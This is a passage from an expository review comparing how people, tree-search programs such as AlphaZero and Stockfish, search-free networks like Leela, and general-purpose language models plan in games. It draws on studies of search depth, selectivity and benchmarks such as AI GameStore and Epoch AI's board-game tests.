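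People who kept most closely to these lines found the winning move 49 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who ranged most widely. They were also more likely to miss a winning move for O.

The same restriction helped an AlphaZero-style program that had little time to search. With 50 simulations per move, its win rate from these positions rose from 27 to 55 percent. From an empty board, where many more plans are possible, the restriction helped only when the program did not search at all.

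### People and programs side by side

These studies allow a rough comparison between people and programs, but "depth" means something different in almost every one. Van Opheusden and colleagues count half-moves in the principal variation of a fitted model, while Eluchans and colleagues count gems, each of which may take several steps to reach. In Leela, depth means how far ahead researchers can detect a future move. Eluchans and colleagues cite averages even for chess players that range from 3.6 moves in one group of studies to 13.8 in another.

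| | People | Programs that search a tree | Networks that play without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions examined | 21–40 trial moves per problem; imagined moves unmeasured | About 80,000 a second in AlphaZero, 70 million in Stockfish | One input position; number of future positions represented unmeasured |
| Depth | One step in new games, 4–6 half-moves in four in a row, up to 40 in chess | Varies by line, with few visits at the far end | In Leela, clearest at the third half-move and faint by the seventh |
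| Selectivity | High; often follows lines opened by the last move | Alpha-beta skips only moves that cannot affect the result; AlphaZero favours moves with high priors | Mostly unmeasured; Leela can represent two lines at once |
| Grouping of pieces | Chunks and templates | None in the tree itself; CHUNKER used a stored library | Go networks track the status of some groups; a shared label is unmeasured |
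| Goal kept between turns | Trial moves tend to continue the last one; persistence over a whole game unmeasured | Can keep part of the old tree, but no separate goal | None in a chess network that sees only the current board; Sokoban networks keep routes in memory |
| Explaining the line | Can give reasons; their accuracy is mostly unmeasured | Can print moves and scores, but not reasons | Gives no explanation; researchers can decode parts of some lines |

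The largest measured difference is in the number of positions examined. In one second, AlphaZero examines about 2,000 times as many positions as Amir and colleagues' participants tried in a whole problem, although the games are different. People must therefore rely far more on choosing the right few moves to consider.

How well people can explain a line is harder to assess. A player can say that a move prepares an attack on the king, which is more useful to a student than a list of moves and scores. But the explanation may leave out what makes the move work, as when a grandmaster justified one of AlphaZero's moves without mentioning the queen sacrifice behind it. Players of four in a row also reported shorter plans than the fitted model estimated, and it isn't clear whether the reports or the estimates were wrong.

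### General-purpose models

Language models don't fit neatly into either type of program in the table, because they can write out possible moves before choosing one. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* states that they play chess through pattern recognition and "intuition", mirroring human play. The chess results it uses to rank the models cannot establish this.

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general-purpose models with 106 people on 100 short games adapted from popular phone and computer games. Each person had two minutes per game. The models also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their actions. The best model scored 8.5 percent of the median human score.

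That figure is a geometric mean, which weights failures heavily. A model that matched people in half the games and made no progress in the others would score only 10 percent. The models in fact made almost no progress in 30 to 40 percent of the games and usually scored well below people in the rest.

The models did worst in games that demanded memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar game works. Slow reactions do not seem to explain this, because the gap was about the same in puzzles and turn-based games. It is harder to attribute the weakness to planning in particular, because many of the games required several abilities at once, and the models' scores fell as the number of abilities increased.

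The models that Ying and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now several generations old. The research group Epoch AI has tested newer ones on the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21 and did not improve with repeated play. But since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has found that the leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best people. The large gap in AI GameStore may no longer exist, although a score in one board game doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better planning.
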